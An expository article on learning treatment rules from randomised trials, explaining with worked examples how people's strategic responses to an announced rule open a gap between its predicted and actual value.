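# Why treatment rules learned from randomised trials can underperform once people respond to them

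## How a treatment rule is learned from a randomised trial, and what the trial leaves out

A treatment rule, or policy, gives the probability that a planner will treat a person, based on the person's observed characteristics, called covariates. The planner might be a health ministry deciding which households get a subsidised mosquito net, or a shop deciding which customers get a coupon. Economists and statisticians have developed ways to learn such rules from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. A large enough trial shows which kinds of people the treatment helps or harms, as well as whether it works on average.

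People in a randomised trial have no reason to change their covariates, because chance decides their treatment regardless. Once a planner announces a treatment rule, some people may change their covariates to get a different treatment. The average outcome under the rule can then differ from the estimate from the trial, sometimes by a lot, though not always for the worse.

### Effects that differ between people

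Every person has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the outcome with the treatment, and Y(0), the outcome without it. The effect of the treatment on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody ever observes it, since each person either gets the treatment or does not. Random assignment gets round the problem for groups. If a coin toss decides, the people who get the treatment resemble those who do not, apart from chance differences, so the difference between the two groups' mean outcomes estimates the average effect. The same comparison works inside any subgroup that researchers can pick out by covariates they recorded before the toss. It estimates the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, which is the average effect among people with covariates x:

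τ(x) = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x ]

where E stands for an average over the population.

In an invented trial, an employment agency tosses a coin for each of 4,000 job-seekers to decide who gets a course of job coaching, then counts the months each person works over the following year. The only covariate is whether a person holds a certificate in basic numeracy.

| Group | Share of job-seekers | Months in work with coaching | Months in work without | CATE |
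|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 40% | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| No certificate | 60% | 3 | 4 | −1 |

The coaching requires some arithmetic, and people who can't do it lose time they would have spent looking for work. The average effect over everyone is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 months.

### The best rule when covariates stay put

The value of a rule is the average outcome it produces. Write π(x) for the probability with which the rule treats people with covariates x. Then

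V(π) = E[ Y(0) ] + E[ π(X) · τ(X) ]

The term E[Y(0)] is the average outcome with no treatment, and the other term adds the effects on the people the rule treats. For the job-seekers, V is 4.4 months if the agency coaches nobody, 5.0 if it coaches everybody, and 5.6 if it coaches only certificate holders.

With no limit on places, that last rule, which treats exactly the people with a positive CATE, is the best one available. E[π(X) · τ(X)] is a sum over covariate values, in which each value x contributes the share of people who have it, times π(x), times τ(x). As long as the shares and the effects stay fixed, the planner can choose π(x) separately for each x. Raising π(x) adds to the total when τ(x) is positive and subtracts from it when τ(x) is negative, so the planner should set π(x) to 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and probabilities in between never do better.

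Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, studied how a planner with only a trial sample could limit the largest possible shortfall from the best rule under full knowledge. The natural procedure, called conditional empirical success, compares treated and untreated people within each covariate group and treats the group if its treated members did better.

Comparing group by group is unreliable when the covariates are many or continuous, because each group then holds few people. It can also produce a rule too complicated to administer. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2015), in *Who should be treated?*, start instead from the set of rules the planner is allowed to use, such as all rules that set a cutoff on a weighted sum of a few covariates. Their method, empirical welfare maximisation, picks the permitted rule with the highest estimated value. To estimate a rule's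 value, the planner keeps only the trial participants whose coin toss gave them the same assignment as the rule would, and weights each by the inverse of the probability of that assignment. With a fair coin, each person counts double. Under the rule "coach certificate holders", about 800 coached holders and 1,200 uncoached non-holders match, and (2 × 800 × 8 + 2 × 1,200 × 4) / 4,000 gives 5.6 months again. The calculation needs no model of how outcomes depend on covariates. *Empirical welfare maximisation with constraints* (2024) describes a case close to real welfare programmes, in which the permitted rules are income ceilings and the method picks the ceiling that maximises the estimated benefit among people with incomes at or below it.

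Often there are too few places for everyone with a positive CATE. *Inferring Welfare Maximizing Treatment Assignment under Budget Constraints* (Bhattacharya and Dupas, 2008) shows that the planner should then rank people by CATE and treat from the top until the places run out. The cutoff rises from zero to the CATE of the last person treated. Bhattacharya and Dupas applied this to a trial of subsidised insecticide-treated bed nets in Western Kenya, where the outcome was whether a household owned and used a net. They estimate that a rule based on wealth and on whether a household has children and a bank account would raise use by about 17 percentage points over random allocation, and by about 9 points over a rule based on wealth alone.

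### The assumption that covariates do not react

All of these methods take the covariates as given. In the formula for V(π), the share of people at each x and the effect τ(x) among them stay the same when the planner changes π. Kitagawa and Tetenov state this as an assumption that potential outcomes and covariates have the same joint distribution among the people the rule will govern as among the people in the trial.

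Sahoo and Wager (2022), in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, call the assumption exogeneity. They consider it plausible when people do not know the rule, or when knowing it would hardly affect their characteristics. The Kenyan bed nets are their example, since a household is unlikely to change its wealth, its size or whether it has a child under ten to get a subsidised net. They do not mention the bank account, which a household could presumably open for that purpose. College admissions are their counterexample, because applicants who know that test scores count can pay for test preparation.

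*Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents* (Munro, 2020) includes several models of behaviour, and a simple one shows how a trial differs from deployment. A person values the treatment at v and incurs a cost c(x) to show the planner covariates x. The person chooses x to maximise v · π(x) − c(x), where π(x) is the probability of treatment for someone who shows x. In a trial with a fair coin, π(x) is one half for every x, so the person shows the x with the lowest cost. That is normally the truth, although trial subjects who suspect that their data will shape a later rule may behave differently. Under a rule that treats only certificate holders, a certificate is worth v, and everyone who can get one at a cost below v will do so.

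Munro sets out deployment as a game in which the planner commits first and everyone else replies:

1. The planner announces a rule.
2. People respond to it by choosing which covariates to show.
3. The planner treats people according to the covariates they now show.
4. Outcomes appear.

The classical theory leaves out step 2, in which people respond to the rule. Including it requires a distinction between raw covariates, which people have before they respond, and reported covariates, which the planner sees afterwards. A changed report can still be true, as when someone retakes a test and reports a better score. A strategic response is any change in reported covariates that a person makes to obtain a preferred treatment, and the manipulation cost is the burden on the person of making that change.

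Step 2 undermines the argument for the positive-CATE rule, because the average effect among people who show x now depends on who has chosen to show it. Munro therefore writes the CATE as τ(π, x), a function of both the rule and the covariates. Suppose the employment agency adopts its trial-learned rule, the one that is best according to the trial data if covariates do not react, and announces that certificate holders will get coaching. The coaching comes with a travel allowance, so people want a place whether or not it helps them find work. Half of those without a certificate get one by copying the answers to the online test. Holders now make up 70 per cent of job-seekers instead of 40, and three in seven of them are people whom coaching sets back by a month. The CATE among holders drops from +3 months to about +1.3 because the make-up of the group has changed, even though the effect of coaching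 on each individual has not.

### Trial value, deployment value and the gap

A rule's trial value is the average outcome predicted from the trial data if nobody responds to the rule. Its deployment value is the average outcome it produces once people know the rule and respond to it. The deployment gap is the deployment value minus the trial value.

The agency's rule has a trial value of 5.6 months. After the copying, its deployment value is 0.4 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.3 months, so the gap is −0.3 months. The rule still beats coaching everybody, which gives 5.0 months. A negative gap means that the trial prediction was too high, but doesn't by itself mean that the planner should have chosen a different rule.

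Copying the answers is an example of pure gaming, a response that changes the covariates but not what the treatment would do for the person. Both potential outcomes stay where they were. Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, gives a more realistic case. A lender or public agency offers a subsidised credit-building programme to applicants whose records suggest that they would benefit. An applicant can become an authorised user on someone else's well-established credit card, which may improve the applicant's credit history without changing their finances. For pure gaming under a rule that treats people with certainty or not at all, Bong proves a short identity:

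deployment gap = E[ τ(X) · 1{the rule would refuse X, but the person gets in by responding} ]

Here X stands for raw covariates, and the bracketed indicator equals 1 for the people it describes and 0 for everyone else. The gap is the sum of the effects on people who get treated by gaming the rule, divided by the size of the whole population. For the job-seekers, it is 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3, as before. If coaching had helped the people who copied the answers, the formula would have given a gain.

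Improvement is a response that also changes the person's real outcomes. Suppose the same 30 per cent of job-seekers earn their certificates by learning arithmetic, and coaching then works as well for them as for the original holders. The deployment value rises to 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8 months, and the gap is +1.2. Improvement can also raise outcomes without changing the treatment effect. If learning arithmetic adds one month of work with or without coaching, these people get 4 months with coaching and would have had 5 without it. The deployment value is then 5.6 and the gap is zero, even though coaching leaves each of them a month worse off. So the gap can be near zero even when the rule treats many people who would do better untreated.

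Neither value subtracts the money or time people spend on responding, such as fees or evenings of study. Bong also leaves this money and time out of the planner's objective, although they determine who responds.

A standard randomised trial cannot supply the deployment value. Munro points out that the best rule depends on how the distribution of covariates shifts when the rule changes slightly, and a trial that gives everyone the same chance of treatment never varies the rule. The planner can assume a model of how people respond, but the estimate then depends on how accurate that model is. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (2026) reports synthetic tests in which a baseline method gave incorrect estimates of a new rule's value when it assumed the wrong behaviour.

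Economists had stated the general problem by the 1970s. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the equations of an economic model summarise people's decisions, and that because good decisions depend on the policy in force, changing the policy changes the equations. A model can therefore forecast well in the short term and still be no guide to the effects of a different policy. Lucas thought people's responses could be predicted, but only under rules that they know and understand. Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984, first appeared in 1975) drew on Britain's troubled experience with a new approach to monetary control after 1971. Its best-known remark is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Neither paper shows how much such relationships would change under a particular treatment rule, or whether the planner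 would be worse off as a result.

### Other reasons a rule can disappoint

A rule can fall short of its prediction even if nobody responds to it. One reason is sampling error, since the planner picks the rule that looked best in a finite sample, and part of its advantage there is luck. Kitagawa and Tetenov show that the expected shortfall from the best permitted rule is at most a constant times √(v/n), where n is the number of people in the trial and v measures how complicated the permitted rules are. For cutoffs on a weighted sum of k covariates, v is k + 1. Halving the bound takes four times as many people, and no other method can guarantee that the shortfall shrinks at a faster rate across all the populations they consider. The guarantees are weaker in some online experiments. According to *Policy Learning with Weak Signals* (2026), there are settings with very rich covariates in which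 no method makes the worst-case shortfall vanish as the data grow, though in its applications fairly simple personalised rules still did better than treating everyone alike.

Collecting more trial data does not reduce the deployment gap. If the employment agency had run its trial on four million people instead of four thousand, it would know the trial value of 5.6 months almost exactly, but it would still get 5.3 months after deploying the rule.

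The people a rule applies to may also differ from those in the trial, as when an agency runs its trial in a city and then applies the rule in the countryside. If only the mix of covariates differs, and the effect at each x is the same in both places, a planner who knows the new mix can reweight the trial data. Kitagawa and Tetenov extend their method to this case. Strategic response also changes the population, but the rule itself causes the change. Munro contrasts this problem with methods that look for a rule whose worst result is tolerable across a set of similar populations. A planner who faces strategic response has to compare rules by how each performs in the population it would produce.

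Spillovers arise when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Bed nets are again the standard example. Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya, in *Estimating the Impact of Means-Tested Subsidies Under Treatment Externalities*, note that a household that regularly uses a net lowers its neighbours' risk of infection and makes them more aware that nets work. The formula for V(π) omits spillovers because it gives each person only two potential outcomes, regardless of how others are treated. *Optimal Treatment Assignment Rules on Networked Populations* (2026) studies rules for people with such links, where treating one person can be worthwhile because it benefits the neighbours. Spillovers can occur even if nobody changes a covariate. A limit on places also connects people, since one applicant's strategic response can raise the score that the next applicant needs.

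## Theory: when strategic responses lower or raise a rule's value

Bong derives the identity for the deployment gap under pure gaming from a model of who can afford to qualify. The model sets the private value of treatment, meaning what the treatment is worth to the person who gets it, at 1 for everyone. A manipulation cost of 0.4 is then 40 per cent of that value. Let b(x) be the lowest cost at which someone with raw covariates x can show covariates that the rule accepts. For people who already qualify, b(x) is zero. Everyone else responds if b(x) is 1 or less. If it is more, they stay as they are, since a change that stops short of qualifying costs something and gains nothing. After the responses, treatment goes to everyone with b(X) ≤ 1, so

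trial value = E[ Y(0) ] + E[ τ(X) · 1{the rule accepts X} ]

deployment value = E[ Y(0) ] + E[ τ(X) · 1{b(X) ≤ 1} ]

The term E[Y(0)] is the same in both lines because pure gaming doesn't change anyone's potential outcomes. People who qualified from the start also count equally in both. Subtracting the first line from the second leaves only the people whom the rule would refuse but who can afford to qualify:

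deployment gap = share of people who get in by responding × average effect of treatment on them

The positive-CATE rule refuses only people whose CATE is zero or negative, so in Bong's model anyone who games the rule to get treated lowers its value or leaves it unchanged. Strategic responses can raise a rule's value if the rule refuses some people who would benefit, as a crude income ceiling might. They can also raise it if the people who respond differ from others with the same covariates, which Bong's model excludes, or if responding improves real outcomes.

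### Harmful treatment and missed benefit

Bong also compares rules with an ideal allocation, in which everyone with a positive CATE receives treatment and nobody else does. The total loss relative to that ideal has two parts:

total loss = E[ τ(X) · 1{τ(X) > 0, no treatment} ] + E[ −τ(X) · 1{τ(X) < 0, treatment} ]

The left-hand part is missed benefit, from people who would gain from treatment but don't get it. The right-hand part is harmful treatment. Under the positive-CATE rule, everyone who would benefit qualifies without doing anything, so there is no missed benefit. The total loss then comes entirely from harmful treatment and equals the deployment gap with the sign reversed.

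In one of Bong's simulations, the population has three groups with different manipulation costs, and the planner estimates the CATEs from data and treats everyone whose estimate is positive. After people respond, this rule treats 87 per cent of the population, although a near-ideal allocation would treat about 53 per cent. The rule gains 0.163 over treating nobody, out of a possible 0.298 or so, and the whole shortfall comes from treating people whom the treatment harms. A stricter cutoff would reduce this harm but would begin to exclude people who benefit.

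### Coupons: the people who respond are the wrong ones

Munro gives the example of a shop that earns $10 on each sale, or $5 if the customer uses a coupon. Half the customers are sure buyers, who buy with or without a coupon, so a coupon costs the shop $5 on each of them. The other half are reluctant buyers, who never buy without a coupon and buy with probability 0.75 if they have one, so a coupon earns the shop an average of 0.75 × $5 = $3.75 on each of them.

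The shop can't see which type a customer is, but it can see whether the customer leaves an item in the online cart for more than a few minutes. Reluctant buyers always do this, while sure buyers check out at once unless they have a reason to wait. They have no reason to wait in the trial, because the shop assigns coupons by coin toss, so leaving an item in the cart perfectly distinguishes the two types. The CATE is +$3.75 among customers who leave items and −$5 among the rest, and the rule learned from the trial gives a coupon to everyone who leaves an item.

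Once customers know the rule, a sure buyer can save $5 by waiting. Munro assumes that the amounts sure buyers would pay to avoid waiting are spread evenly between $0 and $10, so waiting is worthwhile for half of them.

| Customers | Share | Profit each, predicted from the trial | Profit each, after customers respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant buyers | 50% | $3.75 (coupon) | $3.75 (coupon) |
| Sure buyers who wait | 25% | $10 (no coupon) | $5 (coupon) |
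| Sure buyers who don't | 25% | $10 (no coupon) | $10 (no coupon) |
| Average per customer | | $6.875 | $5.625 |

The gap is −$1.25. The identity gives the same figure (0.25 × −$5 = −$1.25), since a quarter of all customers qualify for the coupon by responding and the shop loses $5 on each of them.

With no coupons, the shop would earn $5 per customer. It expected the rule to add $1.875 but gained only $0.625, a third as much. Fresh data on the CATEs wouldn't lead it to change the rule, because the average effect among customers who leave items is still positive, at (0.5 × 3.75 − 0.25 × 5) / 0.75 = $0.83. The combined loss to the shop and its customers is smaller than the shop's loss of $1.25 per customer, because the sure buyers who wait receive that money as discounts, though on average the nuisance of waiting offsets half of that gain.

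### Upgrades: the people who respond are the right ones

In Munro's other example, a firm decides which customers to offer a product upgrade. It earns $5 from any customer who gets no offer. Half the customers are basic users. The offer annoys them so much that they use the product less, and the firm's profit on each falls to $1. The other half are advanced users, who buy the upgrade and bring in $10 each. The effect of the offer is therefore −$4 for a basic user and +$5 for an advanced user.

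The firm sees only whether a customer has completed a certification course. Basic users never complete it. Half the advanced users complete it for reasons of their own, so in a trial 25 per cent of customers are completers, all of them advanced, with a CATE of +$5. Among the other 75 per cent, the CATE is (0.5 × (−4) + 0.25 × 5) / 0.75 = −$1. The trial-learned rule makes the offer to completers only, and the trial data predict a profit of

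0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = $6.25 per customer.

The upgrade is worth $5 to an advanced user and nothing to a basic one. After the firm announces the rule, another quarter of the advanced users decide that the course is now worth taking. They make up 12.5 per cent of all customers, and profit becomes

0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × 5 = $6.875 per customer.

The gap is +$0.625, or 0.125 × 5. These customers had not completed the course in the trial, so a planner might use the trial CATE for non-completers in the identity. That would give 0.125 × (−1) = −$0.125, a small loss where there is really a gain. The CATE of −$1 is an average over basic and advanced users, and only advanced users respond. Bong's version of the identity uses the CATE because it assumes that people with the same covariates respond alike. When they don't, the calculation needs the responders' own effects:

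deployment gap = E[ (Y(1) − Y(0)) · (treatment probability after responding − treatment probability before) ]

This form also covers rules that assign treatment with a probability between 0 and 1, and people who respond in order to avoid treatment, such as a restaurant owner who doesn't want a food inspection. If inspections would have done the most good at the restaurants that avoid them, the rule's value falls even though nobody receives a harmful treatment.

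Imitation makes the cart a worse predictor of who should get a coupon, whereas the certificate becomes a better predictor of who should get an upgrade. The certificate improves because fewer advanced users remain among the non-completers, which lowers the upgrade's average effect on that group from −$1 to −$2.20.

Neither example involves improvement, which would add the change in each responder's outcome under the treatment they end up with. That term made the gap positive when job-seekers earned their certificates by learning arithmetic. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2024) studies such responses, as when an applicant works to raise a language-test score before applying to college. Chen, Chen and Li warn that a badly designed rule can also encourage people to change in ways the planner doesn't want.

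### When a different rule would do better

To find out whether another rule would do better, Munro considers a tiny increase in π(x), the treatment probability for people who show covariates x. Per unit of increase, the value of the rule changes by

f(π, x) · τ(π, x) + s(π, x)

Here f(π, x) is the share of people who show x under the current rule, and τ(π, x) is the average effect among them. Their product, the direct term, measures the effect of more often treating people who already show x. The classical theory has only this term, so the sign of the CATE alone determines whether to treat people who show x.

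The strategic term, s(π, x), measures what happens because a higher π(x) changes who shows x. With a finite number of covariate values it is

s(π, x) = Σ [ π(x′) − π(x) ] · E[ τᵢ · ∂Pr(X = x′ | τᵢ) / ∂π(x) ], summed over all x′ other than x

where τᵢ is a person's own treatment effect. The derivative is the rate at which the share of people showing x′ changes as π(x) rises, and it is normally negative because people leave x′ for x. If x already brings a better chance of treatment than x′, the square bracket is negative too, and the two minus signs cancel. The term is then positive if the people who move benefit from treatment and negative if it harms them. It is larger when more people move, and also when moving makes more difference to their chance of treatment. If x and x′ bring the same chance, moving between them contributes nothing.

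At the best rule, the sum of the direct and strategic terms must be zero or negative where π(x) = 0, zero or positive where π(x) = 1, and exactly zero where π(x) is in between. The table applies this condition to the group that each trial-learned rule treats with certainty.

| | Coupon: item left in cart | Upgrade: course completed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of customers, f | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Average effect, τ | +$0.83 | +$5 |
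| Direct term, f · τ | +0.625 | +1.875 |
| Strategic term, s | −1.25 | +0.625 |
| Sum | −0.625 | +2.5 |

The strategic term for the coupon comes from the following steps. Raising the coupon probability by one percentage point makes waiting worth 5 cents more to a sure buyer. Waiting costs are spread evenly over $10, so another 0.5 per cent of sure buyers wait, who are 0.25 per cent of all customers. Each costs the shop $5, which comes to 1.25 cents per customer for one percentage point, or $1.25 per unit of probability. (The strategic terms equal the gaps in these two examples only because an even spread of costs makes people respond at a constant rate.)

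Because the sum is negative, the shop would earn more if customers who leave items received a coupon with a probability somewhat below one. The best probability is 75 per cent. For the upgrade, the sum is positive, as the condition requires when everyone in a group is treated.

A rule that meets the condition is guaranteed to be best only if the value is a concave function of the treatment probabilities, which rules out separate peaks. Munro describes profit in the upgrade example as concave, but the formula given for it is convex. The conclusion still holds, because a convex function reaches its maximum at an extreme, here one of the four all-or-nothing rules. Offering the upgrade only to completers earns $6.875, compared with $5.50 for offering it to everybody, $5 for nobody and $4.875 for non-completers only.

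The condition also requires the population's response to change smoothly with the rule. Individuals can switch abruptly, as long as they don't all switch at the same point. In Munro's counterexample, everyone ignores the chance of treatment until it passes one half.

### A test based on people who are just willing to respond

A planner may not know enough to calculate the strategic term. For a single yes-or-no covariate, Munro (2022), in *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic*, gives a simpler test of a rule that treats everyone who shows one value and nobody who shows the other. The test uses the average treatment effect among people whose cost of responding exactly equals their private value of treatment. In the coupon example, these people are the sure buyers with a waiting cost of $5, who would stop waiting if the coupon became slightly less certain. If the average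 effect is zero or positive, the all-or-nothing rule satisfies the first-order condition, and it is the best rule if the value is concave.

The upgrade rule meets this condition because only advanced users are on the margin. The coupon rule does not, but a negative average rules out an all-or-nothing rule only if the strategic term also outweighs the direct one. Suppose waiting costs run up to $40 instead of $10. Then only one sure buyer in eight waits, the direct term is +1.5625, and the strategic term is −0.3125. The shop still does best to give a coupon to everyone who leaves an item, although it earns about $0.31 less than the trial predicted.

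No other coupon rule based on the cart would earn more than the learned rule unless more than 37.5 per cent of sure buyers wait. At exactly 37.5 per cent, the gap is −$0.94 per customer, half the trial's predicted gain over offering no coupons. A large negative gap can therefore arise simply because the covariate is less useful than it looked, even when no better rule based on it exists.

The gap depends on everyone who qualifies for treatment by responding, while the test depends on those who only just find responding worthwhile. If treatment helps people who can respond easily but not those on the margin, the gap can be positive while the test is negative. A standard trial doesn't identify either group, so a planner has to use other knowledge to judge who would have a reason to respond.

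### What makes the gap large

Since the gap is a share multiplied by an average effect, it is large and negative only when many people can get in by responding and treatment does them substantial harm. How many can get in depends on how many are near the line and how far they can move. Bong works this out for a case in which the CATE is a linear function of the covariates and changing them by a distance d costs λd²/2. The planner announces that everyone with a CATE of at least k will receive treatment. With the private value written as v, where Bong has 1, a person can raise the CATE that the planner would infer from their covariates by at most

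ρ = B · √(2v/λ)

where B is the change in the CATE per unit of distance in its steepest direction. The rule then treats everyone whose true CATE is at least k − ρ. The reach, ρ, doubles if treatment becomes four times as valuable to people or if moving becomes four times cheaper.

People outside this reach don't respond, however much they want the treatment. In Munro's second version of the coupon example, customers' behaviour varies along a continuous scale, and the cost of changing it rises with the square of the distance moved. Again only sure buyers respond. Profit falls from a predicted $5.72 to $5.49, a drop of $0.23, compared with $1.25 in the yes-or-no version. The drop is smaller partly because sure buyers far from the line find it too expensive to cross, and partly because the two types overlap on the scale from the start, so the shop has less accuracy to lose.

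The Kenyan bed nets are at the other extreme, because few households would respond and the harm would be slight. The main problem with subsidising a net for the wrong household is that someone else could have used it better.

Whether treating the people who respond lowers the planner's outcome depends on how the value they place on treatment relates to that outcome. A $5 coupon given to a customer who would have bought anyway costs the shop $5, and that same $5 is the customer's reason to respond. With the upgrade, the customers who want the offer are the ones the firm makes money on.

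People must also know enough of the rule to respond to it, though the planner needn't have announced it. Chen and colleagues note that consultants and crowdsourcing platforms collect past decisions and work out the rule from them, which is feasible because planners seldom change their rules drastically. But they argue that most people couldn't find the best response to a complicated rule even if the planner published it in full, and would choose among a few options instead. This should make the gap smaller than in Bong's model, where everyone finds the easiest way to qualify.

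Some planners disclose a rule only in part. In the lending example of *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*, a bank tells each refused applicant about a few changes they could make and the chance of approval that each would bring. In the model, applicants then make one of these changes or none, so the bank's choice of recommendations limits how they respond. The bank also sees their original covariates when they first apply. If it published the rule instead, two applicants with different finances could adjust their records until the bank couldn't tell them apart.

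Munro also allows for people who mistakenly believe that anyone who shows the favoured covariate is certain to be treated. If sure buyers believed this about the coupon, half of them would wait regardless of the true probability, so the shop would gain nothing by lowering that probability.

### Smooth effects, and effects that jump

If the CATE changes smoothly with the covariates and the cutoff is at zero, a little gaming does very little damage. The people who get in have CATEs between −ρ and 0. Let h be the density of CATEs near zero, meaning the share of people per unit of effect. The share who get in is then about hρ, treatment harms them by about ρ/2 on average, and

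loss ≈ h · ρ² / 2

The loss grows with the square of the reach because a longer reach admits more people, including some whom treatment harms more. In a new version of the coaching example, suppose the effect of coaching depends on a test score and CATEs are spread evenly from −3 to +3 months of work. Coaching everyone with a positive CATE has a predicted gain of 0.75 months per job-seeker over coaching nobody.

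| Reach, in months of effect | Share who get in by responding | Average effect on them | Loss per job-seeker | Loss as a share of the predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | −0.25 | 0.02 | 3% |
| 1 | 17% | −0.5 | 0.08 | 11% |
| 2 | 33% | −1 | 0.33 | 44% |

Because ρ² equals 2vB²/λ, the loss is proportional to v/λ. If responding becomes half as costly, the loss doubles.

The same arithmetic applies to estimation error. *Faster Rates for Policy Learning* (Luedtke and Chambaz, 2017) considers a planner who treats everyone with a positive estimated CATE. It shows that if the density of CATEs near zero is bounded, the planner's loss is at most a constant times the square of the largest estimation error. An error can change the decision only for people whose true effect is smaller in size than the error. Gaming in Bong's model has the same result as overestimating everyone's CATE by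 ρ, so the bound applies with ρ as the largest error. More generally, if the share of people with effects within t of zero grows like t to the power α, the loss grows no faster than ρ to the power 1 + α. When effects are bunched close to zero, α is small and the loss can be nearly proportional to ρ.

The square law depends on the cutoff being zero. If the agency coaches only people with a CATE of at least one month, and people can move by half a month, those who get in by moving have effects between 0.5 and 1 month. All of them benefit, and the gap is positive and roughly proportional to how far people can move. This assumes that nobody loses a place when someone else gets in. Sahoo and Wager note that earlier work on strategic behaviour, including Munro's, makes that assumption implicitly.

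The square law also fails when the effect jumps at the cutoff. Suppose that coaching sets back everyone who scores below 50 by a month and helps everyone above. If 2 per cent of job-seekers are at each score just below 50, and people can raise their scores by two points without learning anything, 4 per cent of job-seekers get into coaching and lose a month each, a loss of 0.04 months per job-seeker. If the effect instead rose smoothly by a tenth of a month per point, crossing zero at 50, the same people would lose about a tenth of a month each, or 0.004 months per job-seeker. Halving the number of points people can add to their scores would halve the loss when the effect jumps and quarter it when the effect is smooth.

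The coupon example is an extreme case of a jump because there are only two types of customer. The effect is −$5 for one type and +$3.75 for the other, so every customer who qualifies by waiting costs the shop the full $5.

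## Theory: how correlated covariates send treatment to the wrong people

In the coupon and upgrade examples, a customer who qualifies by responding to the rule doesn't displace anyone. But many treatments have a fixed number of places, so each person who gets in keeps someone else out, and the planner's result depends on which person would have gained more. Rules also tend to use several correlated covariates, such as test scores and grades, so it is hard to predict from trial data how well a rule will sort people once they respond.

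Suppose the employment agency can coach half of its job-seekers and chooses them using two arithmetic tests, one taken at home and one taken under supervision. Half the job-seekers are strong at arithmetic and score about 6 on both tests, while the others score about 4 on both. Within each group, scores vary by a few tenths, and someone slightly above average on one test needn't be above average on the other. Coaching adds one month of work for every point a person would score on the take-home test without help.

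In the trial, both tests rank the strong job-seekers first. Under either rule, half the population gains 6 months each, so the trial value is 3 months per job-seeker, counting outcomes without coaching as zero.

The agency then announces its rule. Suppose all the weaker job-seekers know someone who will help them with the take-home test, and none of the strong ones do. This help adds 3 points, so the weaker job-seekers now score about 7 on the take-home test and still score 4 on the supervised one.

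| How the agency fills its places | Trial value | Deployment value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest take-home scores | 3 | 2 |
| Highest supervised scores | 3 | 3 |
| Highest totals on the two tests | 3 | 3 |
| Lottery | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The take-home rule now coaches exactly the wrong half and does worse than a lottery. If only a fraction p of the weaker job-seekers had a helper, the rule's value would be 3 − p, so it would still beat the lottery for any p below one half.

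Coaching helps everyone in this example, so the loss doesn't come from harmful treatment. The identity that Bong proves counts only the people who get in, and would give a gain of 0.5 × 4 = 2 months. When the places are always full, the calculation must also include the people who lose theirs:

deployment gap = share of people who get in by responding × (average effect on them − average effect on the people they displace)

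Here that is 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1.

### Why the trial barely distinguishes the rules

The agency could also rank people by a weighted sum of the two scores. Any positive weights put the strong job-seekers first in the trial, so every such rule has a trial value of 3. At deployment, the strong job-seekers stay ahead only if the supervised test has more than a third of the total weight, which keeps the value at 3. With less than a third, the value falls to 2.

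A careful analysis of the trial would favour the worse rule. The effect follows the take-home score exactly, so once the planner knows that score, the supervised score adds no information about the effect. With enough data, a regression would put all the weight on the take-home test, and more data would only strengthen that conclusion.

The same thing happens in less extreme cases. If a score and the treatment effect are jointly normal, the gain over a lottery from ranking people by the score is proportional to the score's correlation with the effect. Suppose the effect depends on only one covariate, and a second covariate has a correlation of 0.95 with the first. Ranking people by the second covariate then loses only 5 per cent of the gain. With places for half the population, the two rules disagree about only 10 per cent of people, most of them close to the cutoff. In a trial with 1,000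 participants, the difference between the rules' estimated values would be about as large as its standard error, even if the effect varied from person to person as much as the outcome. Yet one covariate might be a hundred times easier to change than the other, and the trial contains no data on how easily people can change either.

Standard methods for simplifying a rule can therefore drop the wrong covariate. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018) study rules that predict an outcome from people's behaviour, a simpler problem than predicting a treatment effect. One of their simulations has two behaviours, and the one that predicts better is also much easier to manipulate. LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks weights and drops the predictors that contribute least, first removes the behaviour that is hard to manipulate.

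### How far a response raises a person's score

Suppose the planner scores people by a weighted sum of covariates, with weight w_j on covariate j, and treats those who score above a threshold. Sahoo and Wager use a model in which changing covariate j by an amount d lowers person i's utility by g_ij · d². The coefficient g_ij can differ between covariates and people. Chance also affects the final score, as in an exam, so the probability of passing the threshold rises gradually with effort. Treatment raises everyone's utility by 1.

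Write m_i for the increase in person i's chance of passing per extra point of score. The person's best response follows in three steps:

1. One more unit of covariate j adds w_j points to the score, which is worth m_i · w_j.
2. That unit costs 2 · g_ij · d_ij at the margin, where d_ij is the change the person has already made.
3. The person stops when the two are equal, so d_ij = m_i · w_j / (2 · g_ij).

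Multiplying each change by its weight and adding them up gives the rise in the score:

score rise of person i = (m_i / 2) · Σ w_j² / g_ij, summed over the covariates j

The weight is squared because a heavier weight gives people more reason to change the covariate and makes each unit of change add more to the rise. For a given m_i, halving the weight on a covariate therefore cuts its contribution to the rise by three quarters. People far from the threshold have a small m_i and hardly respond.

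If effort always succeeds, the largest rise worth pursuing is √(Σ w_j² / g_ij). This extends the reach from Bong's model to covariates that differ in how hard they are to change.

After everyone has responded, each person's score is the raw score plus the rise. Someone who starts behind overtakes someone ahead only if the difference between their rises is larger than the difference between their raw scores. A rise that is the same for everybody, however large, changes no one's position and the threshold moves up with the scores, so misallocation comes from differences in the rise. In one of Bong's numerical examples, members of one group can raise the CATE that the planner infers by 0.90, and members of another group by only 0.35. A member of the first group can therefore get ahead of a member of the second whose true CATE is up to 0.55 higher.

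### Equal ability to respond preserves the ranking

Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021), in *Strategic ranking*, prove a result of this kind for a school that admits a fixed share of its applicants. Applicants differ in skill, and each chooses how much effort to make. The score is skill multiplied by an increasing function of effort, and a given effort is equally burdensome for everyone. In every equilibrium, applicants have the same chance of admission as if the school ranked them by skill alone. This is because more skilled applicants can reach any given score with less effort, so if a score is worthwhile for one applicant, anyone with more skill will choose to score at least as high.

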